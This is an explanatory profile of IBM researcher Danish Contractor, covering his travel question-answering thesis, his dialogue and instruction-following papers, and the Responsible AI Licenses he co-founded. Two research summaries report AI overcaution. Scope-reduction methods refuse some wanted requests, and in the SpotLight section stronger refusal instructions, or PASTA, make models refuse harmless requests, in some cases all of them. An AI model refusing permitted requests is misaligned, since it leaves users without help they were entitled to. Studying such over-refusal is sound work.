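# Danish Contractor: language research and Responsible AI Licenses

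## Who is Danish Contractor, and what has his career been?

Danish Contractor is an Indian computer scientist at IBM. He is known for his technical research on question answering, dialogue systems and language models, which has been his main job for most of his career. He is also known for Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which he developed with Daniel McDuff and others. These legal agreements let developers share AI code and models while forbidding certain uses.

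A few terms recur throughout. Question answering (QA) is the task of having a computer give one answer to a question asked in ordinary language, instead of a list of links in which the reader must find it. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces or scores text; ChatGPT runs on one. A license is an agreement in which the owner of a work permits others to use it on stated terms. Software is open source when its license lets anyone read, use, change and pass on the source code for any purpose. A behavioral-use clause is a license term that permits or forbids particular uses of the licensed work, such as surveillance. Forbidding a use plainly conflicts with the open-source requirement to allow any purpose, and much of the argument over Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) starts with that conflict.

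### Education and first years at IBM

Contractor has a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from the Netaji Subhas Institute of Technology, University of Delhi, and a master's in advanced computer science from the University of Cambridge. The biography at the end of his doctoral thesis, *QA for Tourism* (Contractor, 2021), lists both degrees without years.

In the same biography, he says he has over thirteen years of experience in software development and research, so he was working by about 2008. The date of his Cambridge master's is less certain. In December 2012 he published a paper on summarizing scientific articles with Yufan Guo and Anna Korhonen, who were then Cambridge researchers. He probably earned the degree not long before that, but this is a guess based only on his co-authors.

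He seems to have been at IBM's research laboratory in India before then. By 2010 he was publishing with L. Venkata Subramaniam, the IBM mentor whom Contractor thanks for "the first opportunity to learn and grow as a researcher" and for pushing him towards a PhD. Their two papers that year both deal with noisy text, meaning the misspelled, abbreviated writing that people actually type. The first, from August, is about cleaning such text automatically without hand-corrected examples. The second, from October, is about a more practical version of the problem, a modest form of question answering in which a user types a messy question in one language and the system finds the matching entry in a list of frequently asked questions written in another.

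### Applied systems

Much of his work over the next few years went into systems for particular customers, starting with lawyers who had to review email. In a lawsuit or an investigation, each side may have to hand over its relevant electronic records, and people then have to read through the archives to decide which messages matter. This process is called e-discovery. At VLDB, a database conference held in Seattle in 2011, Contractor, Sachindra Joshi and three colleagues presented a system that sorted emails into groups to speed up the review.

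Two of Contractor's patents cover possible bases for such groups. One is for detecting near-duplicate emails, and the other is for detecting hierarchy among emails, presumably which message answers which. If fifty people received the same circular with different greetings, a reviewer who sees all fifty together can make one decision. Grouping also improves consistency, because a reviewer who sees the copies weeks apart may well mark them differently. In March 2012, Contractor, Joshi and two others published a technical disclosure on finding inconsistencies in e-discovery reviews.

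He next worked on social media, where the text was also noisy. In 2011 and 2012, he worked with Mrinmaya Sachan and others on finding communities in social networks, using both what people wrote and whom they interacted with. Two papers in 2013 described systems that helped companies manage customer relations through social media. In May 2013, he and Tanveer Faruquie, also a co-author on the noisy-text papers, published a short paper on estimating election candidates' approval ratings from social media.

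The election work grew into *Tracking Political Elections on Social Media*, which Contractor and four colleagues presented at IJCAI, a general AI conference, in Buenos Aires in July 2015. The system used people's posts during a campaign to show how the election was developing online. The paper's subtitle, *Applications and Experience*, suggests a report on practice. Systems of this kind are limited because the people who post about an election are not a representative sample of those who vote in it, so a candidate's popularity online can differ from their support among voters.

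By then he was also working on education, a subject he stayed with for longer. School systems publish learning standards, which list what pupils should know or be able to do at each stage. Teachers plan around these standards, but worksheets and videos are rarely labeled with the ones they cover. At a data-mining conference in Vancouver in the spring of 2015, Contractor and five colleagues presented a system that produced these labels for teaching material. Teachers can then search for material by standard.

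A textbook chapter may cover several standards, which makes a single label for the whole chapter of little use, so the group followed up in 2016 with work on splitting documents into segments and labeling each one. A 2018 follow-up paper described a system that divided documents into chunks and generated learning objectives for them, for use by course designers. Two articles in an IBM journal in late 2015 describe the surrounding software, a store for teaching content called the Learning Content Hub and a classroom aid called the Cognitive Learning Companion. Bikram Sengupta, one of the managers Contractor later thanked, is a co-author on all five of these papers.

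His patents and patent applications from his years working on education cover a wider range of topics than his papers. They include a learning graph specific to each student, a way to identify how hard a piece of multimedia is to follow, and surfaces that change shape to give small children something physical to learn from. A patent is not evidence that anyone built the invention.

From about 2018, Contractor's applied work turned to conversation, which brought it close to his research on dialogue. The clearest example is CAIRAA, a tool that follows a customer-support chat in progress and suggests replies to the human agent, along with links to documents to share with the customer. It combines older document-search methods with neural networks, partly to keep it fast enough for live use. *Agent Assist through Conversation Analysis* (Fadnis, Mills, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2020) describes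 a deployed system and demonstrates it in a pilot study with a short video, which is weak evidence of how much it helped. Contractor is the tenth of fifteen authors, and the paper's summary does not specify his contribution.

His applied work all came from team projects in a corporate laboratory, and the author lists show who took part but not who did what. Contractor is first author on the 2015 election and learning-standards papers, which in computer science usually means he did the largest share of the work. He is second author, after Joshi, on the email-grouping paper.

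### A doctorate beside the job

Contractor did his PhD at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi and writes in the thesis acknowledgments that he was a full-time employee of IBM Research throughout. His supervisors were Mausam, a professor at the institute who uses a single name, and Parag Singla. He submitted the thesis, on answering travelers' requests for recommendations and comparisons, in November 2021. His start date is less clear, but he published the first paper from the thesis with both supervisors in June 2016, so the doctorate took more than five years.

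Contractor needed IBM's cooperation to hold two jobs for so long. He thanks four managers for giving him the time and flexibility to do it: Sachin Joshi, Bikram Sengupta, Renuka Sindhgatta and Karthik Sankaranarayanan. Sachin Joshi is very likely the Sachindra Joshi of the email work. Joshi is the most frequent co-author, with seven papers, on the author page *Danish Contractor* in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics research.

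Contractor's supervisors state in the certificate at the front of his thesis that he carried out three of its chapters jointly with undergraduate students, whose own parts appeared in their bachelor's theses. In the acknowledgments, he names five student collaborators and credits all of them with a crucial role in shaping the work.

### Products and awards

The main evidence of how his research affected IBM's business is that same thesis biography. In it, Contractor says that several IBM products had used his research, including IBM Watson Assistant, which companies use to build chatbots, and IBM eDiscovery Analyzer, a tool for the kind of legal review described above. He also says his research led to two new offerings, IBM Watson Enlight for Educators and IBM Cognitive Content Collator.

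The list fits the papers well. Judging by subject matter, the email grouping seems to belong with eDiscovery Analyzer, the dialogue research with Watson Assistant, and the labeling of teaching material with Watson Enlight, but he does not say which results went into which products. The list is also his own account, from a paragraph meant to introduce him, and it does not show how much he contributed to any of the four products.

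Contractor's education work was well under way in March 2018, when he won his best-known award, the Indian edition of MIT Technology Review's Innovators Under 35. The magazine ran that year's edition with the Indian business newspaper Mint, and he was one of ten winners. Mint's announcement, *India's top innovators under 35* (2018), lists him as a research scientist at IBM Research India, in a group made up largely of company founders and university researchers. People sometimes shorten the award to "MIT's Innovators Under 35", which overstates it, since the magazine also runs a global competition that picks 35 people a year. All ten Indian winners automatically qualified for that competition, but qualifying did not place them on the global list. Contractor does not claim the global award, and his thesis describes the one he won as an award for innovators in India.

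The award was still a distinction, since the organizers chose the ten winners from hundreds of applicants, all of them Indian citizens under 35 on 1 October 2017. Each winner gave a three-minute pitch at a technology conference that month. The jurors came mostly from large companies and industry bodies. Mint pictured twelve of them, including IBM's chief technology officer for Watson IoT and Watson Education, so the panel was not entirely independent of Contractor's employer.

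Contractor received the second award as a Cambridge alumnus. In 2020 British Council India, part of the United Kingdom's body for cultural relations, gave him a UK alumni award in the professional achievement category.

### Where he works now

Contractor's latest job title with a firm date comes from his thesis biography, which lists him as a Senior Research Scientist at IBM Research AI in Gurgaon, near Delhi, in November 2021. He had been promoted from "research scientist", his title in 2018. The biography doesn't mention licensing, which is half of what he is now known for, although his conference paper on it with McDuff and six others appeared only seven months later, in June 2022. The omission makes some sense in a computer science thesis.

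He has stayed at IBM since. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025), a May 2025 paper on getting language models to follow instructions more reliably, lists both at IBM Research, with IBM email addresses. The newest evidence is from August 2026, when *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026), a test for AI agents that have to use software tools and search documents, listed Contractor as the last of nine authors, with the affiliation "IBM, Yorktown Heights, NY, USA".

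Yorktown Heights is the headquarters of IBM Research, and the address suggests that he has moved from India to the United States, but all nine authors share that address line and some may work elsewhere. He is listed last, a position that often goes to the senior member of a team. That would fit his years at the company, but it doesn't prove his rank. He was at IBM in August 2026, though neither paper gives his current title.

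## What has he contributed to question answering and language-model research?

Contractor's largest research work under his own name is his doctoral thesis, on answering questions that travelers post on internet forums. He is first author of the papers it is based on. His later language-model papers were all IBM team projects, and he is usually listed in the middle or at the end of the author list.

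Forum questions are harder for a computer to answer than they look. Contractor returns several times to an example in which a visitor is flying to Havana from the UK, will reach the Hotel Florida in the early evening, and wants a good restaurant nearby to avoid going far after a long journey. To answer with the name of a restaurant, a system has to ignore the flight, work out that "nearby" means near the hotel, and judge which restaurants are good. Most earlier research on question answering dealt with single-sentence questions whose answers were often stated outright in a text.

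### Turning the question into a search

The first method in the thesis finds the useful words in a question and sends them to Google Places, a searchable database of businesses and sights. It labels the words that give the type of place the traveler wants, its attributes, and its location. In the Havana question, "restaurant" is the type and "good" is an attribute, while the story about the flight needs no label. A template then arranges the words as attributes, type, "in", and location, which would give a search such as "good restaurant in Havana".

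Training data was the main difficulty. Contractor and a colleague fully labeled 150 posts themselves. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled another 400, with two workers on each post, but the two agreed on only 48% of the type words, 38% of the attribute words and 69% of the location words. Contractor kept the labels on which both workers agreed and treated the rest as unknown, so these 400 posts are only partly labeled.

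A neural network can't learn much from so few examples, so he wrote three things it would otherwise have to learn into the system as constraints. Every question must contain at least one type word. It should contain at least one attribute, and all its type words should be in the same sentence. The first rule is absolute and the other two carry penalties. The program looks for the labeling *y* that obeys the first rule and maximizes

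score(*y*) − η₁·*a*(*y*) − η₂·*s*(*y*)

Here score(*y*) is the network's score for the labeling, *a* is 1 if the labeling has no attribute and 0 otherwise, and *s* is the number of sentences that contain a type word. The two η values set the size of the penalties. If the network gives a slightly higher score to leaving "restaurant" unlabeled, the search could go out without a type of place. The first rule prevents this by making the program pick the most likely candidate.

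The constraints also let the model learn from the partly labeled posts. It fills in the missing labels, following the three rules and keeping any labels the workers agreed on, then trains on the completed posts and repeats the process.

The full system scored 66.4 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of the system's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. The basic network scored 51.0. Adding BERT, an existing language model from Google, raised that to 64.4. The constraints, the partly labeled posts and some hand-designed features added only two more points overall, but they raised the score for the type label, which matters most to the search, from 63.4 to 70.8.

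Contractor then tested the whole system on 190 new forum questions, with people checking the answers. It included a correct place in its top three results for 53.6% of the questions (a measure called Hits@3). A keyword-search system scored 39.4%, even with a person choosing the best keywords by hand, so the relative gain was 36%. When one traveler asked about an "SOM tour" in Salzburg, the system returned Bob's Special Tours, which is known for its Sound of Music tours. Two undergraduates, Poojan Mehta and Barun Patra, contributed to this part, and Patra did much of the work on the constraint models.

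### Answering from reviews

The first method relies on Google to choose the places. If a traveler wants somewhere cheap that suits a large group of teenagers, the system can include those words in the search but can't control how Google uses them. The second method therefore chooses places itself based on their reviews, and it learns how from past questions and answers.

Contractor and his students collected these by searching the replies in forum threads for names of places. Many of the names were not answers, so they wrote filters to remove them. In an adapted version of the Havana thread, the filters remove a square, because it isn't somewhere to eat, and the Hotel Florida itself, because most of the other places named are restaurants. The dataset has 47,124 question-answer pairs from 22,823 questions, and reviews of 216,033 places in 50 cities. Paid workers checked the pairs set aside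 for validation and testing and rejected about 22% of them. Nobody checked the training pairs by hand, so a similar share of those is probably wrong.

The amount of text is a problem. A question has more than 5,300 candidate places on average, and each place has about 69 reviews. Ordinary keyword search doesn't narrow the field well, because restaurant reviews all use much the same words. The system works in three stages instead:

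- **Cluster.** It groups each place's review sentences by meaning into ten clusters and keeps the ten most typical sentences from each, so at most 100 sentences represent a place.
- **Select.** A fast retrieval network called Duet compares the question with every candidate, for example every restaurant in Havana, and keeps the best 30.
- **Rerank.** A slower network reads the sentences for those 30, gives more weight to the ones that bear on the question, and puts the places in order.

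Running the slow network on every candidate took two and a half days for the test questions, which is the practical reason for narrowing the candidates first.

The three stages together reached a Hits@3 of 21.4%, compared with 17.3% for the fast network alone, 16.9% for the slow one alone, and 6.7% for keyword search. Contractor correctly describes this as a relative improvement of nearly 25%, but the absolute gain over the fast network is about four percentage points.

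The 21% score also understates how well the system works. Only places that forum users named, about two per question, count as correct, so a good restaurant that nobody mentioned counts as a mistake. To measure the effect, two people judged the systems' top three answers to 100 questions without knowing which system had produced them. They found a suitable place for 65.6% of the questions, while automatic scoring gave the same answers 33.3%.

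Reranking raised the human judges' score by only about two points, from 63.5% for the fast network alone, compared with ten points on the automatic score for the same questions. A two-point gain on 100 questions could easily be chance. The evidence for clustering is stronger, though it comes only from the automatic score. Hits@3 on the full test set fell to 10.2% when 100 random review sentences per place replaced the clustered ones. Aditi Partap helped extract the data for this part and Krunal Shah helped develop the models, both as undergraduates.

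### Adding distance

About 35% of the second method's errors were on questions that set a condition on location, as might be expected, since reviews seldom give the distance to a particular place such as the Hotel Florida. Contractor and another student, Shashank Goel, built a separate network for distance and joined it to the one that processes reviews.

The system first finds the place names in the question and looks up their coordinates. It drops the names of countries and cities, so "UK" and "Havana" disappear and the hotel remains. For each remaining name *k*, the network reads the question and produces a weight *w*ₖ between −1 and 1. The distance score of a candidate restaurant is

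*S*_L = Σ *w*ₖ*d*ₖ

where *d*ₖ is the distance from the restaurant to the named place. If the traveler wants to be near the hotel, the weight should be negative, so that extra distance lowers the score. If the traveler wants to be far from somewhere, it should be positive. A place mentioned only in passing should get a weight near zero. In a made-up question about two Havana hotels, swapping "close to" and "far from" reversed the pattern of the weights, which suggests that the network had learned the difference.

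The text score *S*_T, from the network that reads reviews, then combines with the distance score:

*S* = α·σ(ψ_T*S*_T)·tanh(ψ_L*S*_L) + β·σ(ψ_T*S*_T)

σ maps its input to the range 0 to 1, and tanh maps it to −1 to 1. The ψ values are scaling factors, and the network computes α and β from the question. Because the text score multiplies both terms, a restaurant next door to the Hotel Florida gains little if its reviews are a poor match. When a question names no places, *S*_L is zero, so the first term is also zero and the score depends only on the reviews.

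On questions that mention a location, adding distance raised the slow review-reading network's score from 14.8% to 18.3%. Simply re-sorting the network's top 30 by distance instead lowered the score to 13.7%, presumably because the nearest restaurant is often not a good one. Adding distance to the full three-stage system brought a smaller gain, from 21.4% to 22.4% over all questions. Also using distance to select candidates raised the score to 22.7%.

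Human judges saw a bigger difference. On a new set of 100 questions, they found a suitable answer for 78% with the distance network and 67% without it. Nearly all the gain came from the location questions, where the figure rose from 64% to 84%. The averages imply that these were half of the set, so the gain is about ten questions. The sample is small, but location questions are where a working distance network should help.

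### Comparing two places

Contractor built a system that helps travelers choose between two places by making comparison tables from separate descriptions of each. It pulls out short descriptive phrases and groups them by topic. In the row on art and architecture, for example, Granada has "moorish-style architecture" and New York has "modern art". The new part was a clustering method that favors groups with phrases from both places.

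He reports that users strongly preferred the balanced groups and learned as much from the tables as from full articles. In the detailed results, users clearly preferred his approach to a standard clustering method, but in the caption he credits the balancing step itself with only "some edge".

### Dialogue research

From 2018 to 2023 Contractor also worked on dialogue systems, mostly with Sachindra Joshi and Gaurav Pandey at IBM. He was second of four authors on a 2018 paper about using example conversations to generate replies and on a 2019 paper about memory for systems that carry out tasks, such as making bookings. In 2021 he was third of four on a paper about generating simulated chats as training data. He was also last of four authors on one paper and second of three on another in a group of 2022 and 2023 papers about replies that draw on outside knowledge. General-purpose language models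 now do much of what these specialized systems were built to do, but basing replies on outside documents, which his later work addressed, is still an active research problem.

### Conversations grounded in documents

A chatbot that answers from a company's documents usually does so by retrieval-augmented generation, in which it searches for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. This gets harder after the first question, because people type follow-ups like "its address?" that depend on what was said earlier. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for such conversations. Contractor is ninth of its ten authors, all at IBM Research.

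The test has 110 conversations, averaging 7.7 turns each, which give 842 tasks. The conversations draw on Wikipedia, a personal-finance forum, US government websites and a cloud provider's technical documentation. Paid annotators wrote the questions while talking to a live system and corrected the passages and answers as they went. The answer needed correcting on 92% of the turns. Some questions can't be answered from the documents, and the right response is to state that.

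Search was much worse after the opening question. The best of three search methods found 89% of the relevant passages in its top five results on the first turn, but only 47% on later turns. These figures include a small gain from having a language model rewrite each question so that it made sense alone. They may also overstate how well the best search method works, since the annotators had used it to build the test.

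Katsis and colleagues then tested nine language models from 2024. Even when the models were given the right passages, none of their answers were as good as those the annotators had corrected. A panel of models scored GPT-4o's answers 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.94 for the corrected answers. GPT-4o's score fell to 0.66 when it had to rely on search. All nine models did badly on the questions with no answer.

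Human raters saw a smaller gap. On a scale of 1 to 4 for faithfulness to the passages, they rated GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B at 3.5 each and the corrected answers at 3.8. The automatic measures correlated only weakly with the raters' preferences (0.33 at best), so their scores are a rough guide. The scores also come from 2024 models, and newer ones may well do better.

### Models that stay on topic

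A shop's chatbot will often write computer code if a customer asks, which may be harmless but isn't what the shop put it there for. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of making a model answer only certain kinds of request and decline the rest. Contractor is the last of the four authors, and David Yunis did the work during an internship at IBM. The paper appeared at AAAI, a general AI conference, in January 2026.

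The simplest way to keep a model on topic is a system prompt that tells it to refuse everything else. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples that always answer off-topic requests with "I cannot answer that." Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of replies, one better than the other. Circuit Breakers, which other researchers designed for dangerous requests, changes the direction of the model's internal representation of an off-topic request until the model can no longer produce a normal answer. A probe leaves the model unchanged and adds a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to determine whether a request is let through.

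Yunis and colleagues tested each method on Mistral 7B in two settings. In one, the model was to accept language tasks such as summarizing and refuse math and programming. In the other, it was to do the opposite. The table reports refusals of requests the model should have accepted and refusals of off-topic requests of a kind absent from its training.

| Method | Language allowed: wanted requests refused | Language allowed: new off-topic requests refused | Math and programming allowed: wanted requests refused | Math and programming allowed: new off-topic requests refused |
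|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| DPO | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

Fine-tuned models almost never refused a wanted request, but in the first setting they accepted 72% of the new off-topic ones, probably because the training examples of what to refuse were all math and programming. Fine-tuning did much better in other experiments with more varied examples. Circuit Breakers worked well even with narrow examples, but it was hard to tune, and small changes in training length could ruin it.

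The paper's advice to collect varied examples and start with fine-tuning or a probe seems sensible. Its criticism of system prompts is less certain to last, because the tests used small models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow a standing instruction more closely.

### Steering attention toward instructions

Models also ignore instructions, especially in long conversations. Venkateswaran and Contractor try to fix this without retraining the model. Their method, SpotLight, lets a user mark part of a prompt as important and increases the model's attention to it. Contractor is the second of the two authors, and they presented the work at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

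"Attention" here is a quantity inside the model. As it produces each word, the model spreads a total weight of 1 over all the words before it, and the weights determine how much each one influences the result. SpotLight measures the share that falls on the marked words, ψ_current, and compares it with a target, ψ_target, which the authors set at 0.1. If the share is too low, it adds

log(ψ_target / ψ_current)

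to the raw score of every marked word, before the model turns raw scores into weights. This multiplies the marked words' weights by ψ_target / ψ_current, and the model then rescales everything to add up to 1 again. If the instructions had 2% of the attention, their weights go up fivefold and they end with about 9.3%. If they already had 10%, nothing changes. An older method, PASTA, adds the same fixed push whether or not the model needs it, and requires a long search beforehand for the right parts of the model to push.

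Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used IFEval, a standard set of prompts with checkable instructions such as a minimum length. SpotLight raised the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction by 5 to 11 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, went from 45% to 54%. Over five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without SpotLight and 9.3% with it.

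SpotLight also improved answers on HotpotQA, a test that scatters the relevant facts among distracting paragraphs. This result needs careful interpretation because the researchers marked the relevant facts for the model, and finding them is a good part of the task.

More attention to the marked text isn't always better. When the marked instruction was to refuse harmful requests, a higher target made the model refuse more of them, but also more harmless requests that merely sounded bad. At the authors' usual setting this was a minor problem, with two of the seven models answering slightly fewer harmless requests. PASTA did far worse, with two models refusing every harmless request. SpotLight also slows models down and uses more memory. On IFEval, Llama 3.1 8B took 4.9 seconds per answer instead of 3.7, though IBM's own Granite model slowed by only about 6%. For IFEval, the authors also had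 to rewrite the prompts first to separate the instructions from the task.

Contractor's other recent papers mostly test what models can do, and he is last author on several. *KCIF*, which he and three colleagues presented in May 2026, measures how well models follow instructions attached to knowledge questions. *Live API-Bench*, from March 2026, tests whether a model can complete a task by calling several outside software services in sequence, choosing from more than 2,500 live ones. Two of its seven authors, Ankita Naik and Anupama Murthi, are also listed first on the later *VAKRA* test.

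## How did he come to AI licensing, and what did he and his co-authors propose?

Contractor co-founded the RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group that has drafted and promoted Responsible AI Licenses since 2019. He is also the first author of *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020), the paper that makes the main case for these licenses.

### How the initiative began

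Before the first licenses appeared, Contractor had joined a public argument about the harms of computing as the eleventh of twelve authors on *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2018). They argued that computing researchers could no longer assume their work does more good than harm. They proposed a small change to peer review that would push researchers to think harder about the damage their work might do. The first author, Brent Hecht, later worked with Contractor on licensing.

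*Position* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with Contractor as last author, dates the idea of the licenses to 2018. It is unclear what form the proposal took. The RAIL Initiative's timeline starts in January 2019, with the release of the first prototype licenses, and the earliest source-code license is dated 12 February 2019.

Contractor doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he took up AI licensing. The RAIL Initiative's blog lists two posts under his name, both from August 2022, but one is about naming the licenses and the other is about a particular license. In its *Call for Participation*, the initiative traces its own origin to concern that people would misuse AI or rely on it without understanding its limits.

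In June 2019 the team spoke at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva, about how standardization could benefit the licenses. The timeline doesn't name the speaker. The group then planned a symposium with AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, to be held at Stanford in March 2020. The pandemic delayed it, and the organizers held it online on 11 and 12 November 2020.

Twenty-nine specialists in AI and law took part in the symposium. The program on the RAIL Initiative's *AAAI Spring Symposium 2020* page lists Contractor as introducing the licenses on the first day and describing plans for an IEEE engineering standard on the second. In a session on harmful uses, participants raised the example of lip-reading software, which can help deaf people but also lets an employer monitor what staff say to each other. A clause banning all lip-reading would also stop deaf people from using the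 software, so a useful clause has to prohibit the monitoring specifically.

### The people involved

Contractor, Daniel McDuff and Julia Haines are listed as co-founders in the biographies at the end of *Reports of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence’s 2020 Fall Symposium Series*, by Ahmad, Bagchi and colleagues. Only people who helped write those reports have a biography there, so the list may leave out other founders. Hecht, Christopher Hines and Jenny Lee also co-chaired the symposium and co-wrote the 2020 paper.

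The six came from different fields. McDuff, an AI researcher at Microsoft Research, spoke at the symposium on the privacy risks of technology that senses people's health. Haines was a user-experience researcher at Google. Lee, also at Google, wrote a post for the initiative's blog in 2023 on the law behind the recent lawsuits over AI. Hines, a lawyer at K&L Gates, spoke on data licenses and AI regulation. Hecht worked at Northwestern University and Microsoft and spoke on what universities could do. Two members of his Northwestern group joined as authors of the longer version of the paper, which appeared in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

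None of them has published an account of who drafted what. Contractor is the paper's first author, which suggests that he did a large share of the work on it, but the initiative issued the 2019 licenses as a group, so they offer no similar clue.

### The case for licenses

The argument starts from the pressure on researchers to share their work. Large AI conferences expect authors to release code with their papers, and some journals require it. Releasing code lets others check the results and build on them.

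But the person who shares an AI system can't predict what others will do with it. With different training images, similar networks can recognize faces, find cancer in mammograms, or spot people in drone footage. Large language models make the problem worse. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, reportedly cost over $10 million to train. Few organizations could afford to build a model like it, so many different applications would depend on the same model.

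Contractor and colleagues argue that the existing safeguards are too weak or too slow. Companies and institutes had published many ethical guidelines by 2020, and a survey of 84 sets found principles such as transparency and fairness in 73% to 86% of them. But nobody can directly enforce a guideline, and a company may publish one mainly to look good, known as "ethics washing". Laws are enforceable, but they take years of debate among politicians who often have no direct experience of computer science. A developer can also withhold a system, as OpenAI at first did with the full version of the language model GPT-2, but then other researchers can't use it.

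A license lets the developer share the system and still set limits on its use. It can apply from the day of release, and the developer can sue a user who breaks it. Contractor and his co-authors add that using a license shows governments and other developers that the technology's owner takes responsibility for it.

The comparison with legislation slightly overstates the advantages of licenses. The user's duty begins at once, but punishing a violation may still take a lawsuit, which the authors call time-consuming and expensive. A license also covers only the work it comes with, so a police force that wants to track a crowd can choose a rival system whose license doesn't forbid it. A law against tracking would apply to every system.

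Contractor and his co-authors also hope that licenses will "democratize" the definition of responsible use, because each developer can set terms that suit the system. This spreads the decision beyond governments and large companies, but only to people who own AI technology, so the people whom the software watches or judges still get no say. The 2022 version partly accepts this criticism, acknowledging that people who refuse a license lose the benefits of the code or data and that licenses may entrench existing power.

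### How a license binds its user

The legal basis for these licenses is intellectual property, which includes copyright and patents. The owner of a program's copyright can stop others from copying it, and so can also let them copy it on conditions. A license has to identify the owner, the user, and the work. It then sets out the restrictions, which may cover location, duration, payment, redistribution, or behavior. Commercial software licenses already commonly restricted behavior. Many, for example, allow a company to use a program only internally or forbid it to modify the code.

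A user who breaks the terms exposes themselves to at least two legal claims. One is breach of contract, because the user agreed to the terms. The other is infringement, because the owner permitted only certain uses, and a user who goes beyond them may be in the same position as someone who never had permission.

Both claims belong to the owner. If a company uses licensed software to follow someone around a city, that person is probably harmed the most, but they aren't a party to the license and usually have no claim under it. Their protection depends on whether the developer, who may live in another country and has lost nothing, decides to enforce the license.

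### Writing the clauses

The paper shows how to write clauses based on two kinds of existing document. One is the AI FactSheet, a standard description of an AI system's purpose, performance and known weaknesses. IBM's website had five examples, including one for a weather-forecasting model.

The weather model was trained on data from the northeastern United States and, according to its FactSheet, performs very poorly elsewhere. Contractor and his co-authors reason that someone could endanger lives by using it for storm warnings or navigation in another region, so their clause forbids the user from forecasting the weather outside the northeastern United States.

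This clause is easy to apply, since a forecast for Florida clearly breaks it. But it forbids more than its purpose requires, because it would also stop a student in Texas from testing how badly the model does there. It guards more against honest mistakes than against malice. A careful user would probably obey it, but might also have heeded a plain warning on the FactSheet.

The other kind of document is a set of ethical guidelines. Contractor and his co-authors use the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI. One principle is that nobody should develop AI to spread "untrustworthy information, lies, or propaganda". They turn this into a clause in which the user promises not to enable the spread of such material. If it spreads by accident, the user must take countermeasures, including using human staff.

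The propaganda clause fits badly with the paper's own advice. Contractor and his co-authors criticize the well-known license for the data format JSON, which requires that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". They argue that a court would struggle to define evil and that most people can persuade themselves they aren't doing any. They recommend clear language and tests that an outsider can check. "Propaganda" is hardly easier to define than "evil", and few people who spread it would use the word for their own work. The authors say the clauses are only illustrations, but the propaganda clause is the first restriction in the sample license at the end of the 2022 version.

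The initiative's first source-code license, from Responsible AI (2019), is more specific. Its surveillance clause forbids using the software to detect or infer whether a person belongs to any class that US federal law protects. It also forbids detecting or inferring features of a person's identity, and lists many of them, including name, address, race, religion, political affiliation, location and medical conditions. The only exception is for inferring age or medical conditions solely to make software or hardware more accessible.

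An outsider could check most of these terms. Whether a program guesses people's religion, for example, is a factual question that requires no moral judgment. But apart from its heading, "Surveillance", the clause doesn't mention watching people, and it covers much that isn't surveillance. Taken literally, it forbids a program that finds cancer in a scan, because the program infers a medical condition. Yet the RAIL Initiative cites faster cancer diagnosis as an example of AI's benefits. The license later bans diagnosis only "without human oversight", which implies that diagnosis with a doctor involved is acceptable. A court might use the heading to narrow the clause, but a hospital's lawyers would have good reason to avoid the software.

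The license also restricts three other areas:

- **Synthetic media.** Users must label realistic fake photos, audio or video.
- **Insurance.** They can't use the software to set premiums or deny claims.
- **Crime.** They can't use it to predict who will commit a crime.

Responsible AI (2022) kept all of these restrictions in version 1.1, and added an explicit duty to make every later user comply with them.

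After a violation, both versions also allow the owner to post a notice for a year stating that the license "was violated by the Licensor". The licensor is the owner, so the drafters presumably meant the licensee. The sample license in the 2022 paper repeats the mistake.

### Detecting and punishing violations

Contractor and his co-authors advise owners to decide in advance how they will detect violations, what the consequences should be, and how they will enforce the terms. Detecting violations is the hardest part. An owner can often find an unauthorized copy of a photo online, but has little chance of noticing that someone is running a spelling corrector without permission. The use of an AI model on a company's private servers is similarly hard to detect. If the company uses the model to infer employees' religion, the developer may never find out.

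The paper suggests that a license can require annual audits or regular reports, though the 2019 license requires neither. Such requirements could work between two companies that negotiate a contract, but they are much less practical for free code that anyone can download. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) warns that without tools to track how people use licensed models, violations of the licenses and cynicism about them may grow.

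Contractor and his co-authors recommend matching the response to the violation. A notice may be enough to correct an accidental violation, while others do irreversible damage. By contrast, the 2019 license lets the owner respond to any forbidden use by ending the agreement, disabling the software through instructions built into it, and demanding every copy back.

Enforcement depends heavily on where the software runs. If the owner hosts the model and others reach it over the internet, the owner can cut off a user who breaks the terms. Once someone has downloaded the code, the owner usually has to threaten legal action. This is a serious weakness in the argument, because the paper starts from the case of researchers who release their code, and they cannot cut off users this way.

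Developers are also unlikely to have much money for lawyers. The paper gives the example of a large corporation that breaks the license terms of a system an independent developer shared online. As a partial answer, Contractor and his co-authors suggest that developer communities publish lists of violations and find lawyers who will work for free, perhaps on cases where one company has broken several licenses. They admit that naming and shaming may have a limited effect. The 2022 version adds that enforcement means extra work for developers, many of whom are volunteers. The authors also acknowledge that unenforced licenses could become another form of ethics washing, the same criticism they make of guidelines.

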